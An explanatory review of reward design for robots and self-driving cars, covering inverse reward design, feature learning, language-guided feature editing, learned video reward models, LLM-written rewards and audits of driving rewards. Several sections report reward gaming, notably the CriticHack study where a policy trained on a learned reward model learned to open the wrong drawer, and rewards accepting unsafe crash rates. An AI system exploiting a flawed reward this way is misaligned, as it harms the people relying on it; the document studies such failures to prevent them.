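"Inverse Reward Design" compared two robots in a grid world called Lavaland, where the robot has to reach a target and the designer prefers dirt to grass. The designer's map had no lava, but about 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted avoided it. In another version, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The second robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

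In both versions, the robot already had features that distinguished lava, and only their weights were uncertain. In a harder version, no feature identified lava, and the reward was a weighted sum of 50 raw measurements that varied with the terrain. The robot still avoided lava, because some weightings consistent with the written reward penalised it. All the methods did much worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

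The method therefore needs measurements that distinguish the unfamiliar thing from familiar ones and whose weighted sum can match the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the method would probably fail if the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, because no weighted sum of these is likely to match the true reward. The method doesn't help a coffee robot whose only feature is path length, because the robot has no feature for laptops and so no weight on them to be uncertain about.

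Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot would avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as lava. A household robot might keep a cup away from a new coaster until someone told it what the coaster was for. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

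Once a robot detects that a feature is missing, it could ask for demonstrations and learn a new reward from its raw measurements, but that takes a lot of data. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) instead proposes asking the person to teach only the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues developed the idea further in 2022.

The person teaches with feature traces, short movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the robot's hand above the laptop and lead it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

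A neural network then learns to assign each state a number that falls along every trace. Training uses the same formula as for choices between trajectories, but compares two states on a single feature. Since every earlier state in a trace should score higher than every later one, a short movement provides many comparisons. Traces in one experiment averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length provides 465 pairs. Training also pushes the values of all starting points toward the same high number and those of all end points toward the same low number. If a trace starts or ends partway between the two, the person can enter a percentage.

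When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates β from the effort, as before. If β is below a threshold, it asks for traces. It adds the feature it learns from them to its reward with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain to adjust that weight. This assumes the person knows what they were trying to correct, which seems reasonable just after pushing the arm.

The researchers taught a seven-joint arm six features, including height above the table, closeness to a laptop and a personal space that extended further in front of a person than to the side. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. A feature that penalised moving above or between two objects needed more, and with ten traces the network learned only its general shape.

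Non-experts could also teach features. In an online study, 12 people used a mouse to drag a simulated arm, teaching it three features with ten traces each. The errors were much closer to those from expert traces than to those of an untrained network, though all 12 had a technical background. Several found the mouse frustrating but said they knew which movements they wanted to show. Once a robot had learned a missing feature from expert traces, its reward generalised better than one a neural network learned from demonstrations. Its reward usually still generalised better when the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

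The designer's choices still limit what a robot can learn from a trace. The network received the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects in the scene, and the orientation of its hand. A person could teach the robot to keep away from a laptop if the laptop's position was among these inputs, but could not teach it to be quiet if it had no microphone. Training on positions and orientations together was difficult because the measurements were correlated, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two. Someone therefore had to decide in advance which kind of measurement a feature could depend on. The method also learns only features that depend on a single state and that a person can show by moving the arm.

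### Using language to narrow down the inputs

Saying "stay away from the laptop" takes less effort than providing ten traces. Hwang and colleagues use such instructions in Masked IRL to help a robot interpret demonstrations. The robot's state consists of 19 numbers: the position and orientation of its hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. A language model reads the instruction and marks the relevant numbers. During training, the software changes the other numbers at random, one at a time, and penalises the reward network if its output changes.

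If the instruction is only "stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path. For example, if the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model can complete the instruction as "stay away from the table". The model recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined 242 preferences, one for each way a person could like, dislike or ignore five features, excluding the case of ignoring all five. A network that received the instruction but no relevance marks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to perform equally well. On a real arm, the trajectories Masked IRL chose were worse than the best available, but the shortfall was 44.8% smaller than that network's. With perfect relevance marks, it was 59.4% smaller.

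The language model's mistakes were mostly keeping irrelevant numbers rather than missing relevant ones. With clear instructions, it kept every relevant number, and about 79% of the numbers it kept were relevant. When another model had first completed a vague instruction, the language model missed about 12% of the relevant numbers. Such mistakes do less harm with the training penalty than they would if the software deleted the unmarked inputs. In simulation, deleting those inputs worked poorly when the marks came from a language model.

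Masked IRL deals with irrelevant inputs rather than missing ones. If someone tells the robot to stay away from a vase, there is no input to mark as relevant, because none of the 19 numbers gives the vase's position.

### Editing the feature list

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a method that changes the feature list itself. The person watches what the robot plans to do and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o, then edits the list using three operations:

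- **ADD:** The model judges whether the existing features can account for the correction. If they can't, it proposes a new feature and writes code to compute it.
- **GENERALIZE:** The model infers the purpose of the correction and broadens features that are too narrow. Distance from the laptop might become distance from any electronic device.
- **MASK:** The model considers each feature separately and removes those that are irrelevant to the task.

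The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. Language works well for specifying what matters, but demonstrations are better for showing how much it matters.

The researchers first tested FLEX in grid worlds. In one, a kitchen, the robot had to avoid a hot stove and kettle but could ignore the fridge. The correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three operations. In one scenario, the robot began with features for the stove, the fridge and its goal, so it had to drop the fridge feature and broaden the stove feature to cover all sources of heat.

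The experiments compared FLEX with three other methods. ALGAE, from 2024, only adds features. MFE starts with an exhaustive list and removes whatever seems irrelevant. USF asks the language model for a complete new list in one step. In the table, 1 is the reward of the best possible trajectory and 0 is the reward of the worst.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | MFE | USF | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
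| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

FLEX and USF used the same language model, so FLEX's advantage over USF came from dividing the work into steps. USF did well in one scenario but scored only 0.64 when all it had to do was add a feature. When the researchers ran each of FLEX's operations separately in 105 trials, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%.

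The scenarios favour FLEX because each contains only problems that its operations can fix. None includes a feature with the right name but an unsuitable formula, like the table feature that people's demonstrations didn't match. FLEX can also introduce problems of this kind. The prompt includes sample code that measures how far the robot's hand is inside a 0.4 m radius around each relevant object, then averages the results. If the language model copies this approach, holding coffee over a laptop counts half as much when a phone is also at the far end of the table, though the laptop is in just as much danger.

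GENERALIZE also depends on how someone has described the scene. Each object comes with a list of properties, and the language model may broaden a feature only to a property on those lists. The laptop and the phone are both labelled "electronic". If nobody had given the phone that label, a feature for electronic devices would not have covered it.

### When corrections build up

The researchers then tested what happens over a series of corrections. A simulated seven-joint arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball, and the objects on the table changed between stages. For coffee, the stages were:

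| Stage | Objects | Correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" (a mistake) | Add the bowl |
| 2 | A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| 3 | The bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None is apparent |
| 5 | The phone without the laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalize to electronics |

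In stage 4, a robot that has learned to protect only the laptop also protects the phone, because the two are in the same place. The person sees nothing to correct until someone takes the laptop away and the robot stops protecting the phone.

On average across the three tasks, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and continued to do well at every stage. The other methods needed more corrections. They also got worse as corrections accumulated, because they kept spurious features, failed to broaden old ones and overfitted to the latest stage.

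These results complicate Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features rather than too few. A mistaken feature for the bowl does no harm while the bowl is far from the laptop, but it makes the robot move the coffee towards the laptop once the two are close together. Extra features also make the next missing one harder to detect, because they give the robot more ways to explain what people do. Removing features avoids both problems, but judging a feature irrelevant from a single correction is risky, because it may matter when the objects on the table change.

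### Do people teach what they really want?

Twelve people tried FLEX, ALGAE and MFE in a study with simulated versions of the same tasks. They watched the robot's current trajectory and a goal trajectory, then typed a correction at each of five stages. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047), and significantly higher than MFE for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). They also rated FLEX highest for ease of use and collaboration, but these differences weren't significant.

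The study took place in simulation because some of the other methods produced erratic arm movements. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. They haven't yet tested FLEX with people correcting a physical robot as it learns.

The researchers also chose what participants would teach, giving them preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics to compare everyone's results with the same goal. The studies of β and feature traces did much the same. This is a sensible way to measure how well a method learns, but it leaves open whether people notice when a robot's behaviour conflicts with their own wishes and whether they can explain what is wrong, since both are easier when they can see the goal trajectory.

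A language model could also easily guess the assigned preferences. Most people want to keep coffee away from laptops, candles away from tissues and bowling balls away from wineglasses. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Someone who drinks coffee while typing might want the cup beside the laptop. If they say "Mind the phone" and FLEX broadens this to all electronic devices, the robot may be unable to treat the phone and the laptop differently. Further demonstrations could only adjust the weight on the combined feature, so the person would have to notice the problem and ask for separate features.

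Even for common preferences, FLEX uses a correction only to decide which features matter. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop" and the laptop is already on the list, the word "further" doesn't change the weights. The person would have to demonstrate how far the robot should stay.

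## Do neural networks and language models remove the designer's choices?

The methods described so far repair a feature list, but many current robots don't have one. Their policies turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Their rewards come from a neural network that scores video, or from code written by a language model. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, claims in its title that the old way of designing rewards is over.

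There is a good argument for this view. A robot that relies on hand-chosen features learns nothing from comparing two coffee paths whose features are equal. But the camera images of the two paths differ, so a network that receives the images can learn to score the paths differently.

The new methods also work on real robots. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model and used it to improve a robot arm's policy on tasks for which nobody had written a reward. Success on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice, with people needed only to reset the scene. Success on a two-stage task rose from 20% to 70%.

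But a network that can represent a preference won't necessarily learn it. People still choose the cameras, the training recordings, the definition of success, the number assigned to each video frame and the wording of the prompt. Any of these choices can determine whether the robot takes the laptop into account.

### How a reward model scores a video

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and sorts them by what each score measures.

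| Family | Question | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | A probability of failure |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Relative | Which is better? | A preference between two videos |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | Seconds until completion |
| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Progress, success and a preference together |

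Robometer is a hybrid built on a model that already handles images and text. It receives an instruction and eight frames of video. For each frame, one output estimates progress and another estimates whether the task is complete. The progress output assigns probabilities to ten values between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. If the model also receives a second video, a third output predicts which video shows the task done better.

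The training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues label the frames of a successful demonstration by elapsed time, so frame t out of T gets a progress label of t/T. Only the last frame counts as a success. Most failed attempts have no progress labels, so the model learns from them through comparisons. These pair a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, the right task with a different one, or a normal clip with one that runs partly backwards.

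### What elapsed time assumes

In an eight-frame demonstration, the fourth frame gets a label of 0.5 whatever the robot is doing. Suppose one demonstrator steers the coffee round the laptop, another carries it over the keyboard, and both put the cup down in the right place. Both demonstrations get the same labels, rising from 0.125 to 1 in equal steps. Robometer's comparisons don't separate them either, because it compares attempts at the same task only if they differ in outcome or progress, and both of these count as complete.

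The label therefore assumes that a successful demonstration is good throughout and advances at a steady rate. If the arm stops for two of the eight frames to let someone pass, the label rises by 0.25 while the cup stays still. If every demonstrator happens to avoid laptops, the network may learn to score a path over a keyboard lower because it differs from the demonstrations, but the labels don't require this.

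A person's judgement can still influence the network. Some recordings come with an evaluator's score for the whole attempt, which Robometer uses as the final progress label. If an evaluator gives the path over the keyboard a lower score, the network can learn to distinguish it from the other path. The people who select and grade the recordings then make the value choice, rather than the engineer who writes a reward.

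Reversed clips are meant to supply the setbacks that successful demonstrations lack, but Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a real setback, such as a dropped object, happens forwards in time. They tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled with the parts of the task that were complete at each moment. Robometer detected 26% of the one-second steps in which task progress fell, but more than half of the cases where the robot undid something it had already achieved.

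A common test of reward models checks whether their scores rise steadily through successful videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues ran this test on a control that used only elapsed time, and it got the maximum correlation of 1.000, higher than any of the models. In videos where the robot suffered setbacks or didn't finish, nearly two thirds of the models usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In one video, a robot that was supposed to put books back knocked the shelf over. Five of the nine models examined lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but two ended with higher scores than before.

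The camera and the prompt also affect the result. None of the models could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment, and changing the main camera changed their judgements more often than rerunning the same video. A designer can prompt the same language model to compare two frames or to score a whole sequence. For GPT-5.6 Terra, switching from comparing frames to scoring sequences lowered a combined measure of how well it detected progress and setbacks from 0.56 to 0.39.

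These weaknesses matter less for sorting recordings than for training a policy. The three best models picked out the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice, which is good enough for sorting. But a policy that trains on the score can find behaviour that scores higher than it should.

### Bad outcomes with good scores

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human evaluators on real robot videos. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs the way people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate example, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

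Tian and colleagues attribute the models' errors to training data that contain too few failures. The models get no information about force, touch or sound, but Tian and colleagues note that the human evaluators saw the problems without those signals too.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on such a score. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer's success score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real arm, the policy trained on Robometer's score opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8% before training.

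An engineer watching the success rate would have seen it improve, and could have checked Robometer beforehand and found that it separated successes from failures well, because most failures were clumsy attempts that opened nothing. But opening the wrong drawer looks much more like success, and Robometer could barely distinguish it from opening the right one.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by which outcomes replace others during training. Before training, about 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer, and 69% were clumsy attempts that failed in other ways. Suppose the first two outcomes get equally high scores, and training makes each of them 1.8 times as common relative to the clumsy attempts. Successes then rise to about 25% and wrong-drawer failures to about 20%, both replacing clumsy attempts.

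Their repair edits the video before scoring it. Software redraws each frame with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. This removed the increase in wrong-drawer failures without reducing success. But it also reflects a choice about what matters, because it hides any damage the robot does by moving those objects. If the instruction is to bring the coffee and the arm knocks a laptop off the desk, the edited video shows the laptop where it was.

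### Scoring imagined videos

Some systems score a robot's planned actions before it carries them out. A video world model generates a video of what would probably happen if the robot took those actions, and a reward model scores the video. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked these scores by running the same actions in a simulator.

At each of 384 starting points, the reward model chose between an existing trajectory and four alternatives. It chose an alternative 310 times, and 219 of those were worse than the existing trajectory. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the improvements were larger than the losses. Most of the mistakes were fairly small. Only 23 of the 310 choices met the researchers' strict definition of overestimation, which requires a predicted quality of at least 0.58, an actual quality of at most 0.42 and a gap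 of at least 0.20.

Kong and colleagues then trained a second model to spot scores that were likely to be too high, and added a rule that the predicted improvement must be large enough. Together, these checks cut the share of replacements that made things worse from 71% to 53%. On videos of a real robot, the reward model alone chose attempts that completed the task in 45 of 60 cases, but only 35 were free of problems such as collisions. With the extra checks, the figures were 47 and 42.

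The quality measure in this study is itself a hand-written formula. The network learns from video, but its target is

quality = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E) × (0.35 + 0.65S)

where P is progress, G is whether the robot pursued the right goal, M is how well it handled the object, E is steadiness and S is safety, all between 0 and 1. Two further rules cap the result when safety is low or when both progress and goal scores fall short. An attempt that is perfect except for a safety score of 0.4 gets 0.61. A perfectly safe attempt with 0.5 on everything else gets 0.50 and ranks lower. Someone with a laptop on the desk might prefer the opposite order.

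The safety score covers abnormal contact, excessive movement and sudden changes in the scene. An arm can hold coffee over a keyboard without causing any of these. The designer chose what to score when defining the network's training target, so a person looking only at the finished reward model wouldn't see those choices.

### When a language model writes the reward

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the reward as code. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available measurements. It wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the software trained a policy on each. A separate fitness function scored the policies. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with a record of how each reward term had changed during training, and wrote 16 new ones. The researchers ran five rounds of this and repeated the search five times for each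 task.

Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. The researchers scored the finished policies by the same measure that had guided Eureka's search, which favoured Eureka, but they also kept training settings that suited the experts' rewards.

GPT-4 chose the features, but people supplied the measurements and the fitness function. For 20 of the tasks, fitness recorded only whether the robot had succeeded. The search tries 400 candidate rewards per task, but it doesn't favour rewards that protect something the fitness function ignores. *RDA* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that had to deliver a package. With either a human-written reward or Eureka's, it delivered the package but kicked or threw it.

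*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) notes that writing a good fitness function can be as hard as writing a reward, because success may be too vague or complicated to put into numbers. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) therefore also has the language model derive the measure of success from a written description. This removes one human decision and makes the description more important. *The End of Reward Engineering* itself warns that language models can write plausible but unsafe rewards, and it suggests requiring human approval when safety is at stake.

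### EARS: agreeing on features, then weighing them

Eureka has to train many policies, which is slow in simulation and could be dangerous on a real robot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed a two-stage method called EARS that produces a reward without running the robot or a simulator.

In the first stage, two copies of Gemini 3 hold a conversation, one in the role of a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and a list of the available measurements. The conversation follows a fixed plan:

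1. They list objectives that people might have.
2. They keep the objectives that the available measurements can capture.
3. They write a short program to compute a feature for each one.
4. They estimate the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over a whole trajectory.

The second stage sets the weights. The software generates trajectories by picking a random total for each feature from its estimated range. Each trajectory is only a list of totals, such as the number of severe infections and the number of weeks under lockdown, so it may be physically impossible. The software then picks two trajectories that differ in at most two features and whose ranking is still uncertain. A judge says which is better, and the software adjusts the weights to fit the answers.

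Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three of the problems Pan and colleagues had used: pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Each problem had two "true" rewards for EARS to recover. In one set of tests, the judge was a language model that had read a detailed description of the true reward. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model the same description and asked it to write the reward directly. They scored each resulting reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely its ranking of real trajectories matches the true reward's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

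| Task | What the true reward measures | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Severe cases, strict or changing rules, and tightening rules when infections are low | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic | The same, without the last item | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | Health risk and insulin use | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Financial cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Driving | Speed, safe distances and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
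| Driving | Average speed alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |

(Both insulin rewards also include a huge penalty if the patient dies, and the first driving reward gives nothing after a collision.)

EARS made the largest difference on health risk in the insulin task but helped little with the driving reward that combined several aims. When the descriptions were less detailed, closer to what a careful person might write, EARS had no clear advantage on the first pandemic reward and did worse than direct writing on the combined driving reward.

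The detailed descriptions included exchange rates between objectives, but they often failed to help a language model that wrote the reward directly. For health risk in the insulin task, the model scored 0.16 with no description of the reward, 0.27 with a realistic description and 0.21 with the most detailed one, differences well within the margin of error. Detail did help when the aim was simple, such as average speed, where the score rose from 0.67 with no description to 1.00 with the most detailed one.

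The choice of features also made a large difference. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the raw measurements as features, the score for health risk fell from 0.74 to 0.44, and the score for financial cost fell from 0.71 to 0.07. In these tests, a simulated judge made the comparisons, not a language model. The insulin task has 96 raw measurements, and the software wasted questions on irrelevant ones. A short list of relevant features still has the advantages it had in 2004, even if a language model now writes it.

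### What the judge never sees

A weakness of EARS's format is that a judge who sees only feature totals can't object to anything the feature list leaves out. Suppose the two language models select path length and cup tilt as the features that matter for the coffee robot. The judge compares a path of 1.0 m with one of 1.3 m, both with the same tilt, and prefers the shorter one. The laptop's owner would give the same answer, because the question doesn't mention the laptop.

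This is worse in one way than asking people about videos or letting them push the arm. Someone who watches the arm cross the keyboard can complain, and someone who pushes it away may produce a correction that fits the listed features poorly, which Bobu and colleagues' method is designed to detect. In EARS the judge's answers fit the listed features well, so the designer gets no such warning.

The tests with a simulated judge had the same limitation. The true rewards apply to real trajectories, so the researchers first fitted a substitute that scored imagined trajectories by their feature totals. Anything the features missed was also missing from the judge's preferences. The final score can still reveal an omission, because it uses the original reward and real trajectories. But this check requires a true reward, which nobody has when designing a reward for a new robot.

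Omissions are best caught in the first stage, when the stakeholder can still name new objectives. In the published tests, a language model acted as the stakeholder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't yet tried EARS with human judges, and they note that people may find it hard to compare trajectories that couldn't happen. A designer could also show people a few real or simulated trajectories before using the reward and ask what they dislike, though this gives up part of the saving that makes EARS attractive.

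A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may list concerns that an engineer would miss. An engineer who has spent a month on motor control, for example, may forget that cups leave rings on wooden tables. A language model can list dozens of such concerns in seconds, and FLEX's results suggest that it can turn a person's remark into a sensible feature. This is a good reason to use one when drafting a list. However, the Eureka and EARS experiments don't directly test whether a model lists concerns that engineers miss, because they score finished rewards and don't check which concerns the lists left out.

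The advantage is probably also greatest for common concerns. A language model can guess that people don't want coffee on a laptop, but not that the person at this desk keeps a hearing aid under the papers on the left. The second step of the conversation also drops even a good suggestion if the robot can't measure it. Keeping a list of dropped objectives would take almost no effort and would show the designer which sensors to consider adding.

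### Explicit and learned features compared

| | Explicit features | Features learned from images |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what a person or a language model has listed | Potentially anything the cameras show, if training gives the network a reason to use it |
| Legibility | Anyone who reads code can inspect the terms | People have to infer what matters from scores on test videos |
| Ease of correction | Edit the list, then retrain the policy | Collect and label new examples, then retrain or prompt the reward model |

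Learned features could cover more than hand-chosen ones, but they won't necessarily do so. Robometer can respond to a laptop that nobody listed, but its progress labels don't train it to. Neither approach can account for some concerns without more sensors. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues say that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until the effects become visible, and that they haven't trained it to predict dangerous states. They suggest adding a separate output for safety, but somebody would have to decide what counts as unsafe.

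Explicit features are easier to read than a network's parameters, though their names can mislead. One of the rewards printed in the Eureka paper, for turning an object in a robot hand, subtracts an "angular velocity penalty" when the object spins faster than 0.5. The formula makes this penalty shrink as speed increases, when one would expect it to grow. The penalty is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5. Anyone who works through the line of code can easily find the mistake. In a network with four billion parameters, no single line contains such an error, so an engineer would have to discover it from the robot's behaviour.

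When reward terms are legible, people can also ask why each one is there. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the terms from people's objectives, partly to avoid rewarding intermediate behaviour that nobody wanted for its own sake.

Telling a learned reward model what it got wrong may not be enough to correct it. Tian and colleagues gave one model written descriptions of typical failures, and its agreement with people barely improved. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and pulling. On the hardest tasks, the model also needed examples with a score for each moment, which brought an improvement of about 10%. Retraining can achieve more. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues raised Robometer's agreement with the correct ranking of attempts from 0.44 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but they retrained it on about 11,000 recordings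 of failures and corrections, more than a person who wants one laptop protected is likely to have.

With explicit features, that person needs one new term, if the robot knows where the laptop is. In a home, the position would probably come from a network that recognises objects in camera images, and that network can fail too. But an engineer can test the narrow question of whether it finds the laptop, and can give the distance from the laptop whatever weight the person wants.

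## How can a feature set be audited?

An engineer can read a reward written as code, but terms that look sensible individually can still add up to a bad reward. In 2021, Knox and colleagues published eight checks for finding such faults and applied them to rewards for self-driving cars. The table shows how the coffee robot could fail each check.

| Check | How the coffee robot could fail it | What a failure means |
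|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | It earns a bonus for approaching the goal and loses nothing for moving away | A fault |
| Order of preference | It earns more by spilling the coffee halfway than by staying still | A fault |
| Risk tolerance | Its reward favours making the trip even if one trip in ten ends in a spill | A fault |
| Loopholes | After training, it moves in circles to collect the same bonus repeatedly | A fault |
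| Missing attributes | No term measures danger to the laptop | A warning |
| Redundant attributes | One penalty covers spills and another covers cleaning, so some damage counts twice | A warning |
| Trial-and-error design | An engineer adjusted the weights until one learning algorithm behaved well | A warning |
| Incomplete description | The published reward omits the discount factor or the rule for ending a trial | A warning |

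Only the check for missing attributes directly tests for omissions. The designer compares the reward with a list of outcomes that people might care about. For driving, the list includes travel time, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. The check won't find an outcome that is missing from both the reward and the list.

### What the checks found in driving research

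Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping rules.

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used reward shaping and two more arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for overtaking, and one penalised it for changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers in the closer study used shaping, but none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the reward for the outcome or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

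Knox and colleagues checked the order of preference by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and the crash had the higher return in seven of those. This can happen if the reward for progress before the crash exceeds the penalty for crashing, or if small penalties for waiting add up.

The teams may not have noticed because they judged the reward by the driving it produced. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error, which Booth and colleagues later linked to overfitting. If a learning algorithm happens to find reasonable driving, the designers have no reason to calculate the return of a crash.

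### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

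10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance, assuming that each crash happens halfway along the route:

km per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length

Here p/(1 − p) is 5, so there are five successful trips for each crash. On a 10 km route, the car covers 50 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the trip that ends in a crash, so a collision every 55 km is acceptable under this reward.

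Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. A car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, since it multiplies the rate of police-reported crashes by an estimated 37-fold risk from alcohol, but only an enormous error would explain the gap.

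A designer can also use the calculation in reverse, starting from an acceptable crash rate. To require 100,000 km between collisions on the same 10 km route, the designer would have to set the return for a crash to about −100,000 instead of −50.

A penalty that large could prevent the car from learning to drive. A beginner crashes often, so staying still may be the best policy available to it. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that two learners trained only on penalties ended up with speeds near zero. Those rewards are an extreme case because they gave nothing for progress, but the paper also describes overly cautious driving under a richer reward whose safety penalties dominated.

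Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the crash penalty during training until it reaches its proper value. The final reward should reflect how bad a crash is, regardless of how well the current learner drives.

They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that a designer can add them up without choosing separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60, which a designer can compare with the cost of fuel or a late arrival. These prices justify the weights independently of the training process, but somebody still has to think of each outcome before pricing it.

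### What later work on driving found

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that nine of the publications they reviewed left comfort out of the reward. The rewards also consistently ignored fuel and other costs. Many gave the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some of these papers also appear in the 2021 review, so the agreement between the two reviews is not fully independent.

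Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards apart from the eight checks, which they consider impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving. They suggest building on software that automatically generates dangerous traffic situations. That would help with loopholes, but someone would still have to decide which resulting behaviour is bad.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most driving rewards are still weighted sums, and too many terms make a reward harder to tune and can obscure the main task. A designer who adds a term for every omission will eventually run into this problem.

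The reward function in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) would raise several of the same concerns. It rewards distance along the lane and speed, penalises distance from the lane's centre, and adds a reward or penalty at the end. The lane-centre term is the sort of shaping that Knox and colleagues criticised. The speed term is largely redundant because speed, added up over a trip without discounting, is proportional to the distance driven, which the first term already rewards.

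Scores for individual driving behaviours can reveal an omission that the overall score hides. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested a planner trained with a reward that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The planner did poorly on comfort and on both measures of lane behaviour. On interPlan, a benchmark with many difficult interactions, a planner trained by the same method scored 42.1 overall, slightly more than the 41.7 of a planner that follows hand-written rules. Its comfort score was 11, against 94 for the rule-based planner.

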